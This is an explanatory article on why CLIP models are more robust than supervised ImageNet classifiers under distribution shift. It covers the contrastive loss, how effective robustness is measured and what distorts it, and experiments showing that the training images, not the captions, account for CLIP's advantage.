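# Effective robustness of CLIP and supervised image classifiers as training data covers more visual domains

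## How CLIP and supervised classifiers learn, and what a distribution shift is

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a method of training a computer vision model on images and the text that accompanies them on the web. OpenAI published it in 2021, and researchers now use the name for both the general method and OpenAI's own models. In supervised classification, the older method, people sort images into a fixed list of classes and the model learns to predict the class. Both kinds of model recognise objects in ordinary photographs well, but CLIP models tend to lose much less accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other images unlike those photographs. The usual measure of this advantage is effective robustness, which is roughly how much more accurate a model is on unfamiliar images than baseline models that do equally well on familiar ones.

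### The supervised classifier

A supervised classifier consists of an image encoder and a linear layer. The encoder $f$ is a neural network (ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is a common choice) that turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $z = f(x)$, its embedding. The linear layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for every class $k$ on the list, and gives that class the score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. For $N$ training images with correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a list of $K$ classes, the cross-entropy loss is

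$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot z_i + b_{y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k \cdot z_i + b_k)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1, and training adjusts the encoder and the linear layer together to reduce the loss.

The standard training set is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Each label is only a position in the list of classes, so replacing the class names with arbitrary numbers would not change the loss. The list also limits the model to one task. As OpenAI explains in *CLIP*, the post that announced the method, using an ImageNet model for another task requires building a new dataset, adding a new output layer and training again.

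### CLIP's contrastive loss

CLIP keeps the image encoder and puts a text encoder $g$ in place of the linear layer. The text encoder turns a caption $t$ into a vector of the same length as the image embedding. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$ be their similarity divided by a temperature $\tau$, a number that the model also learns. The loss is

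$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{-\log P_i-\log Q_i}{2}, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$, and $Q_i$ is the probability that it gives to the correct image for caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because it trains the model to match images to captions and captions to images.

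*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) recovered the original Flickr text for several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs. Three of these have the ImageNet labels "drake", "rocking chair" and "payphone"; their owners had titled them "Reflected Duck", "Silent Rocker" and "A Phone Call at Night". Suppose these three photographs and their titles form a batch, and partway through training the scores $s_{ij}$ are as follows (the numbers are invented).

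| Image | "Reflected Duck" | "Silent Rocker" | "A Phone Call at Night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Rocking chair | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Payphone | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Along the rows, the model gives the correct caption a probability of 0.91 for the drake, 0.67 for the rocking chair and 0.94 for the payphone. Down the columns, it gives the correct image 0.94, 0.79 and 0.84. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, about 0.17. A model that could not tell the pairs apart would have a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10. Most of the loss comes from the rocking chair, so the next training step mainly pulls that image towards its own caption and away from the one about the phone call.

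Each row of this calculation is a cross-entropy, with caption embeddings in place of a classifier's class weights, so CLIP's loss is similar to a supervised classifier's. But a supervised classifier would compare the drake with the same 1,000 class vectors at every step, whereas CLIP compares it with the captions in the current batch. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, used batches of 32,768 pairs drawn from 400 million. A batch that large may contain several ducks, in which case the word "duck" is not enough to identify the right caption. Other details can help, such as the tags "lake" and "water" that the owner of the drake photograph also gave it.

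OpenAI chose the contrastive loss for its efficiency, not its robustness. OpenAI had first tried to predict text from images but had trouble scaling that up. In small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive loss was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given ImageNet accuracy.

### Zero-shot classification

CLIP's training produces no list of classes, so a user who wants a classifier has to make one out of text. The user writes each class name into a set of $M$ templates, or prompts, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds every prompt $p_m(c)$ for class $c$, and the user scales these embeddings to length 1, averages them and scales the average to length 1 again:

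$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{g(p_m(c))}{\lVert g(p_m(c))\rVert}, \qquad w_c = \frac{\bar v_c}{\lVert \bar v_c\rVert}.$$

The prediction for an image with embedding $u$ is the class with the largest $u \cdot w_c$. For example, in two dimensions, suppose two prompts for "dog" have the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their average is $(0.8, 0.4)$, which becomes about $(0.89, 0.45)$ when scaled to unit length. An image with embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 0.98 for "dog". If the vector for "cat" is $(0, 1)$, the same image scores 0.6 for "cat", so the prediction is "dog".

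The result is an ordinary linear classifier without offsets, whose weights come from words instead of labelled images. Radford and colleagues averaged 80 prompts per class for ImageNet. Some of those prompts name a style, such as a sketch or a sculpture, which may matter when the test images are sketches. "Zero-shot" means only that the model was not trained on labelled examples of the task. Its training data, 400 million images from the web, surely still included both dogs and drawings of dogs.

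### Distribution shifts and domains

Test accuracy is an estimate of how well a model will do on further images of the same sort. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) formalize this by treating the test set as a sample from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of image and label, so that error on the sample estimates error on $\mathcal{D}$. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ behind the test data. Under such a shift, in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on $\mathcal{D}$) may be a poor guide to out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on $\mathcal{D}'$).

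One reason distribution shifts reduce accuracy is that a model can rely on spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data but not in general. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a model can use the background to predict the label, but it may then misclassify a tortoise in the water. Similarly, a model that relies on texture and colour can fail when the test images are line drawings.

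*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain as a group of images with a common style, such as natural photographs, sketches or paintings. Moving from photographs to sketches is a distribution shift. So is moving from photographs of upright chairs to photographs of overturned ones, although the domain is the same. Both are natural shifts, which come from real variation in images. Fang and colleagues distinguish them from synthetic shifts, where someone alters existing test images by computer, for instance by adding blur or noise. The evidence on CLIP's advantage comes mainly from natural shifts.

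### The test sets

Five test sets built on ImageNet's classes recur in this research, and three of them contain only photographs. For one of these, ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new images by repeating ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, though the switch should have made almost no difference. Sampling error could explain about one point. Years of tuning on the old test images didn't seem to be the cause either, because newer models, which had more such tuning, lost less accuracy than older ones. Keeping only the easiest new images restored nearly all of the original accuracy, so a slight change in difficulty seems to have been enough to cause the drop.

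The distribution shift in *ObjectNet* is larger and deliberate. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the overlapping classes, the accuracy of ImageNet models dropped by 40 to 45 points.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The final 7,500 images are unaltered, and people classify about 90% of them correctly. An ImageNet classifier scores close to zero partly because the filtering removed the images that a similar model got right. No CLIP model was used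 in the filtering, so any comparison on this set favors CLIP.

The other two sets change the domain. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, chose such images because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch from black-and-white sketches, matching the classes and size of the ImageNet validation set.

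DomainNet is a separate collection with its own 345 classes of common objects and about 0.6 million images. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, divided it into six domains:

- Real: photographs and other real-world images, about 510 per class.
- Clipart: about 150 images per class.
- Infograph: infographics that contain the object, about 150 per class.
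- Painting: about 220 per class.
- Sketch: about 220 per class.
- Quickdraw: 500 drawings per class by players of the online game "Quick, Draw!", stored as pen strokes and redrawn as lines.

For every domain except Quickdraw, the images came from web searches such as "aeroplane painting", and an image was kept only if two annotators agreed on it. Because all six domains contain the same classes, an experimenter can train on photographs and clipart of a class, hold out its sketches, and test on those. The ImageNet test sets are less suited to this because each covers only one kind of shift and has no matching training set.

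### The finding of 2021

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 that had trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. On ImageNet's own validation images the two were equally accurate. On the shifted sets they were far apart (accuracy in per cent, rounded):

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76 | 76 |
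| ImageNet-V2 | 64 | 70 |
| ObjectNet | 33 | 72 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25 | 60 |
| ImageNet-R | 38 | 89 |
| ImageNet-A | 3 | 77 |

The accuracies are best compared across each row. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, chosen to avoid near-identical breeds and similarly fine distinctions, so CLIP's 89% there does not mean that cartoons are easier for CLIP to classify than photographs. Across seven shifted test sets, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift.

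OpenAI's first explanation was that ImageNet models "cheat", like a student who studies only past exams, and that zero-shot CLIP cannot do so because it never trains on the benchmark. To check this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image embeddings using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets did not improve. So some of what a model gains from ImageNet's labels is specific to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues cautioned that this does not show that training on ImageNet causes the whole gap, since the size and variety of CLIP's training data, or its use of language, might also be responsible.

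The two models in the table differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle this. Fang and colleagues count five differences, leaving out the design and size of the network because Radford and colleagues had already found that these did not affect CLIP's robustness.

| | ImageNet classifier | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1.28 million | 400 million |
| Kind of images | Almost all photographs | Web images in many styles |
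| Text in training | None, only a class label | A caption for each image |
| Loss | Cross-entropy over a fixed list | Contrastive, over the batch |
| Classifier at test time | Linear layer learned from labels | Class vectors made from prompts |

An older result suggested that the number of training images and the kind of images affect robustness separately. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard ImageNet set, and its error on renditions fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help, but Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. If the kind of images also explains CLIP's robustness, a supervised classifier trained on CLIP's images should do about as well on sketches as CLIP does. If it did worse, the captions, the loss or the prompts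 would have to account for the remaining gap.

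## How effective robustness is calculated, and what can distort it

In OpenAI's comparison, the CLIP model and the ResNet-101 were equally accurate on ImageNet, so the difference between their scores on sketches was easy to interpret, but few pairs of models match so well. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted images too, so a higher score on sketches may only mean that a model is better in general. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing changes, found that larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but their higher accuracy on unchanged images explained this advantage.

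Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, to separate robustness from general accuracy.

### The baseline and the distance from it

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. They called 78 of them standard models, meaning that the developers had used only ImageNet's own training images and no special technique for robustness. These 78 define what is normal. Each has an in-distribution accuracy, on ImageNet, and an out-of-distribution accuracy, on a shifted test set such as ImageNet-V2. The baseline $\beta$ is a curve through these pairs that predicts the second accuracy from the first. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its actual out-of-distribution accuracy minus the prediction:

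$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

The curve is a straight line after a change of scale. Before fitting, Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as $x$ approaches 100%. On this scale, going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%. Raw accuracies stop at 0% and 100%, so they can follow a straight line only over part of their range, and in practice the logits gave the closest fits. The baseline is then

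$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(m\,\text{logit}(x) + c\big), \qquad \text{expit}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where expit converts the result back to an accuracy, and $m$ and $c$ come from a linear regression over the standard models.

Two models are enough to show the calculation. According to Fang and colleagues, a typical classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet loses 12 points on ImageNet-V2, which leaves 63%. Suppose a weaker classifier scores 57% on ImageNet and 44% on ImageNet-V2 (these two numbers are invented). In logits, the two models are the points (1.10, 0.53) and (0.28, −0.24), and the line through them has slope $m \approx 0.95$ and intercept $c \approx -0.51$. It predicts 69% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 80% on ImageNet, and 83% for a model with 90%. The expected drop shrinks as ImageNet accuracy rises, from 13 points at 57% to 12 points at 75% and 7 points at 90%, so comparing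 the drops of two models directly would favour the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

CLIP models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet reach 69% on ImageNet-V2. The baseline predicts 63%, so their effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. The table adds two hypothetical models, A and B, whose accuracies come from Taori and colleagues (all figures in per cent or percentage points).

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Baseline prediction | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Effective robustness |
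|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical classifier | 75 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| CLIP | 75 | 63 | 69 | +6 |
| Model A | 90 | 83 | 76 | −7 |
| Model B | 80 | 69 | 75 | +6 |

Model A classifies slightly more of the shifted images correctly than model B, but its effective robustness is 13 points lower because a standard model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet would classify many more of them correctly. Model A is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers on those images.

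Because of cases like this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy when a developer adds a robustness technique to a given model. The two measures can have opposite signs, as with adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered slightly to fool it. On a test that uses the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP's lead on DomainNet is clearer in effective robustness than in raw accuracy.

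### Why ordinary models fall on a line

The baseline is useful only if ordinary models lie close to it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to recent neural networks. They used the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and closely resembles the logit scale. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy. For 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Old and new methods mostly fell on the same line, as did models stopped partway through training.

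To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analyse a very simple case. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An image is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, and it is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distribution shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + \eta\Delta$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy and applying the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, gives

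$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\eta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is the classifier's distance from that line. If the training data contain no information about $\Delta$, then $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are unrelated, and in high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. With $d = 100{,}000$, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.003, so every classifier lies almost exactly on the line.

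A classifier can lie above the line if its training data contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues suggest this is one reason pretraining on other data sometimes helps. It also fits the idea that CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on drawings, although a model with two classes and linear classifiers can only illustrate that idea.

### Where the line breaks down

Some shifts do not produce a line. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' slides scored between 50% (chance) and 95%. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, adding random noise to the test images reduced the linear fit to 44%. The fit rose to 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as expected from the theory.

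ImageNet-A accuracy follows a bent line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy. Because the dataset was filtered with a ResNet-50, weaker models score close to chance, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines to the weaker and stronger models. Many later comparisons leave ImageNet-A out.

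Spurious features can also bend the line or reverse its slope. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the accuracies of models trained on data with a spurious feature formed a moon-shaped curve. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label. When some training labels were wrong and the models had fit those labels, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The usual positive trend returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

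Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line, even where it fits well, can result from averaging over very different images. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for images on which the trend reverses, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The groups it found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) describes chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall but worse ones for patients with an enlarged heart or enlarged tissue around it.

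A search for exceptions will usually find some, so their existence alone proves little. But these groups are large and their images share recognisable features, which makes them harder to dismiss. Effective robustness is an average over a whole test set, so a model with a score of 6 points could still be worse than the baseline on a large part of it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if that feature stops being helpful in the test images. They derive the conditions under which this happens and show that the line then disappears. Most of the leading test sets they checked still showed the line. On such a test set, high effective robustness would be weak evidence that a model ignores spurious features, though it could still be good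 evidence that the model handles that particular shift.

### Training on fewer images

CLIP's training set was about 300 times as large as ImageNet, which could explain its robustness. Taori and colleagues tested the effect of size alone by training models on random subsets of ImageNet, from one half to one thirty-second of the full set. The smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models stayed on the baseline. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125 did not change effective robustness either. Miller and colleagues got the same result on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data.

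A random subset has the same mixture of images as the full set, only fewer of each kind. If 1 in 1,000 training images is a drawing, about 1 in 1,000 images in the subset will be too. The model learns less about everything, and its two accuracies fall together, much as they would for any weaker model. In the Gaussian model above, a smaller sample makes $\theta$ worse at separating the classes but adds no information about $\Delta$. Removing all the drawings, by contrast, would change the distribution.

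Fang and colleagues conclude from these results that the size of the training set does not explain CLIP's effective robustness, though it does affect accuracy. However, the experiments only cover sets up to the size of ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues allow that size might begin to matter once accuracy on the original distribution is near its maximum. Results from larger datasets suggest that size alone is not enough. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNet-V2, while several models trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5 points. On ImageNet-R, some models with extra training data gained as much as 29 points and others gained nothing, but nobody outside the companies knew how many drawings the extra data contained.

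### Random guesses and weak models

It is possible to raise a model's effective robustness by making the model worse. Suppose that for a random fraction $q$ of the images, someone replaces the model's prediction with a random guess among $K$ classes. Both accuracies change in the same way:

$$\text{acc} \;\to\; (1-q)\,\text{acc} + \frac{q}{K}.$$

With 1,000 classes, the second term is negligible. If half of the predictions become guesses, the typical classifier from the table drops from 75% to 37.5% on ImageNet and from 63% to 31.5% on ImageNet-V2. For a classifier with 37.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the baseline from the earlier example predicts only 27% on ImageNet-V2. The classifier's effective robustness therefore rises from 0 to 4.5 points, although it gets half as many images right. Replacing half of CLIP's predictions with guesses raises its effective robustness from 6 to 7.5 points.

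Replacing some of a model's predictions with random guesses raises its effective robustness because guessing removes the same share of correct answers from both test sets, whereas ordinary weaker models lose a larger share on the shifted one. A classifier that only guesses shows no drop, since it is equally inaccurate on every test set. Fang and colleagues used this effect as a control when they varied CLIP's prompts, and found that some prompts raised effective robustness only as much as random guessing would have. The same control is worth applying whenever a change to a model lowers its accuracy and raises its effective robustness.

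Weak models are difficult to compare even without any guessing. The example baseline predicts 7% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 10% on ImageNet, so a model that scored 10% on both would have an effective robustness of only 3 points, while one that scored 75% on both would have 12. A small score can therefore mean either that a model is not robust or that its accuracy is too low for robustness to show. This matters for experiments that train CLIP from scratch on small datasets, where accuracy is often low. Fang and colleagues describe one of their supervised classifiers, trained on relatively few images, as hard to compare with CLIP for this reason.

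### The choice of reference test set

So far, "in-distribution" has meant ImageNet, which is accurate for a classifier trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP, whose training images came from elsewhere on the web. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch can determine which model looks more robust.

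One study compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr images with their text. It used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set and measured reference accuracy on both ImageNet and a test set made from held-out YFCC images. The YFCC images were labelled automatically when their tags matched exactly one ImageNet class. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models and so appeared more robust. With YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet models appeared more robust because they were mostly above the line for YFCC models.

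A model tends to score lower on a reference test set that does not match its training data. The baseline then predicts a low out-of-distribution accuracy, which the model can easily exceed. This also raises the effective robustness of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which was 3.9 points when Shi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the reference and CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of it, as the shifted set.

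Their remedy is to predict out-of-distribution accuracy from two reference accuracies, one for each training set:

$$\beta(x_1, x_2) = \text{expit}\big(m_1\,\text{logit}(x_1) + m_2\,\text{logit}(x_2) + c\big).$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's height above it. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They repeated the analysis with 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Each comparison uses the same baseline for both groups.

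| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models have negative scores in the third column because Shi and colleagues fitted the single-reference line to all the models, not only to those trained on ImageNet. CLIP's lead over the ImageNet models is therefore larger than its own score. With ImageNet as the only reference, the lead is 4.2 points for YFCC and 11.0 points for LAION. With two references, it falls to 0.7 points for YFCC and almost exactly zero for LAION. The two-reference plane also predicts accuracy much better than the line. In the LAION comparison, the plane accounted for 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, compared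 with 22% for the line.

Shi and colleagues then applied the two baselines to models not used in the fit. One was OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs. Its average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, so some of the advantage on renditions remained. This remaining advantage is hard to interpret because the CLIP models used in the fit were trained on far fewer images.

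Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers, even though CLIP classifies far more sketches correctly than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. The two-reference measure compares CLIP's accuracy with that expected of a model that matches CLIP on both ImageNet and LAION. If LAION contains many drawings, a test set taken from it will contain some too, and a model that is good at drawings will have a higher baseline. Controlling for LAION accuracy may then remove the benefit of diverse training images that the comparison was supposed to measure.

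The method assumes that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted test sets. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that those test sets may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data, and Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. On this reading, the result supports the view that CLIP's advantage comes mostly from its training images, with little from the captions or the loss.

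The remedy also requires a reference test set for every training set. The training data for the original CLIP models are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can make one for them. A simpler solution is to train CLIP and a supervised classifier on the same images, so that one reference test set works for both.

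## Captions against labels on the same images

Fang and colleagues made this comparison by finding captions for images that already had labels.

### ImageNet-Captions

Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, where owners can add a title, a description and tags. An ImageNet release from 2011 lists the web address of every image, so Fang and colleagues could retrieve the original text from Flickr. They found 642,147 Flickr images in the standard classes and kept the 463,622 that were in the standard training set and whose text had no profanity. In 94% of these, the class name appears in the text. Tags contain it most often (74%), followed by titles (52%) and descriptions (29%). The median caption has 17 words, and about 90% of captions are in English.

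Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on these pairs. Their supervised classifier had the same image encoder with a linear layer on top, and was trained on the same images with ImageNet's labels. The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet, compared with 31.5% for CLIP.

To compare the two kinds of model at equal accuracy, one needs weaker classifiers. Fang and colleagues trained several on random subsets of the images, which lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images scored 29.3% and 33.8% on ImageNet, on either side of CLIP's 31.5%. Interpolating between them gives the results to expect from a classifier exactly as accurate as CLIP (all figures in per cent):

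| Test set | CLIP | Classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 11.7 | 12.1 |

The CLIP model trained on captions is a little ahead on ObjectNet and a little behind on the other three test sets. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions do not make a model more robust than labels do when the images are the same. Neither kind of model comes close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

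### How much the text matters

The choice of text had a large effect on accuracy. All the models in this table are ResNet-50s trained on almost the same images.

| Text paired with each image | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| Title | 26.2 |
| Title and description | 27.8 |
| Title, description and tags | 31.5 |
| Class name in a template, then all of the above | 34.7 |
| Class name in a template, nothing else | 50.5 |
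| No text (classifier trained on labels) | 48.7 |

Adding descriptions and tags to the titles raised accuracy by 5.3 points. This may be partly because almost half of the titles lack the class name, which is usually among the tags. Keeping only English captions cut the full set to 367,000 pairs and lowered accuracy to 26.5%, so cleaner text did not make up for having fewer images.

The longer captions did not raise effective robustness. Compared with the classifiers as before, the model trained on titles averages 0.6 points above expectation, and the model trained on all the text averages 0.4 points below. Both differences are too small to mean much at such low accuracies.

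CLIP was most accurate on ImageNet when its training text was the class name in a template, such as "a photo of a payphone". This text gives CLIP the same information as the classifier, and their ImageNet accuracy was about the same. CLIP was somewhat less accurate under distribution shift, scoring 17.4% on ImageNet-R against the classifier's 21.5%, and 7.5% on ImageNet-Sketch against 10.8%. Missing information cannot explain this gap, but the models differed in loss, optimizer and number of training epochs, so the cause is unclear.

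Fang and colleagues also tried adding captions to the full ImageNet training set. CLIP trained on templates alone reached 76.6%, close to the 77.2% usually quoted for a ResNet-50 classifier. Adding the Flickr captions or OpenAI's text encoder, in five different ways, gave results between 76.0% and 76.9%. The captions therefore added almost nothing for a model that already had an accurate label for every image.

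### A text encoder trained on 400 million captions

Half a million Flickr captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much about language. Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text encoder and an untrained image encoder to test whether OpenAI's much larger set of captions was responsible for CLIP's robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed. Accuracy under shift rose only as much as would be expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy.

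This rules out one explanation, that a text encoder with a good knowledge of language is enough to make the image encoder robust. The image encoder in this experiment was still trained only on ImageNet photographs, while OpenAI's was trained on 400 million images with their captions.

### The same test on Flickr images

The next experiment takes the reverse approach, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust. It uses YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection that Shi and colleagues also used.

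Fang and colleagues replaced CLIP's training with two steps. They first trained the model with SimCLR, which uses neither captions nor labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the model to match copies of the same image. In the second step, they searched the images' titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. If an image's text contained exactly one class, they used that class as its label, and they discarded all other images. They then trained the model as an ordinary classifier for one epoch on the remaining 1.7 million images, 11% of the total.

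CLIP trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% under distribution shift. The model trained in two steps reached 35.7% and 18.8%. The table compares these results with the scores under shift, again estimated by interpolation, that the ImageNet-Captions classifiers would get at the same ImageNet accuracy. The comparison is valid only if the averages for YFCC-15M cover the same four test sets as before.

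| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) | Expected from ImageNet-Captions classifiers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet-Captions | 31.5 | 11.7 | 12.1 | −0.4 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-Captions, OpenAI's text encoder kept fixed | 38.3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, YFCC-15M | 37.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 | +4.5 |
| SimCLR, then classification, YFCC-15M | 35.7 | 18.8 | 14.3 | +4.5 |

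Changing the images adds about 4.5 points, while changing the supervision adds nothing. The YFCC-15M models show robustness even though they are about as weak as the ImageNet-Captions models, which answers the possible objection that the latter were too weak for any robustness to show. The YFCC-15M models use a different network, a vision transformer, but Radford and colleagues had found that the network made no difference to CLIP's robustness. The problem of the reference test set still applies, because ImageNet is not in-distribution for either YFCC-15M model. This affects the size of the 4.5-point gain more than the tie between the last two rows.

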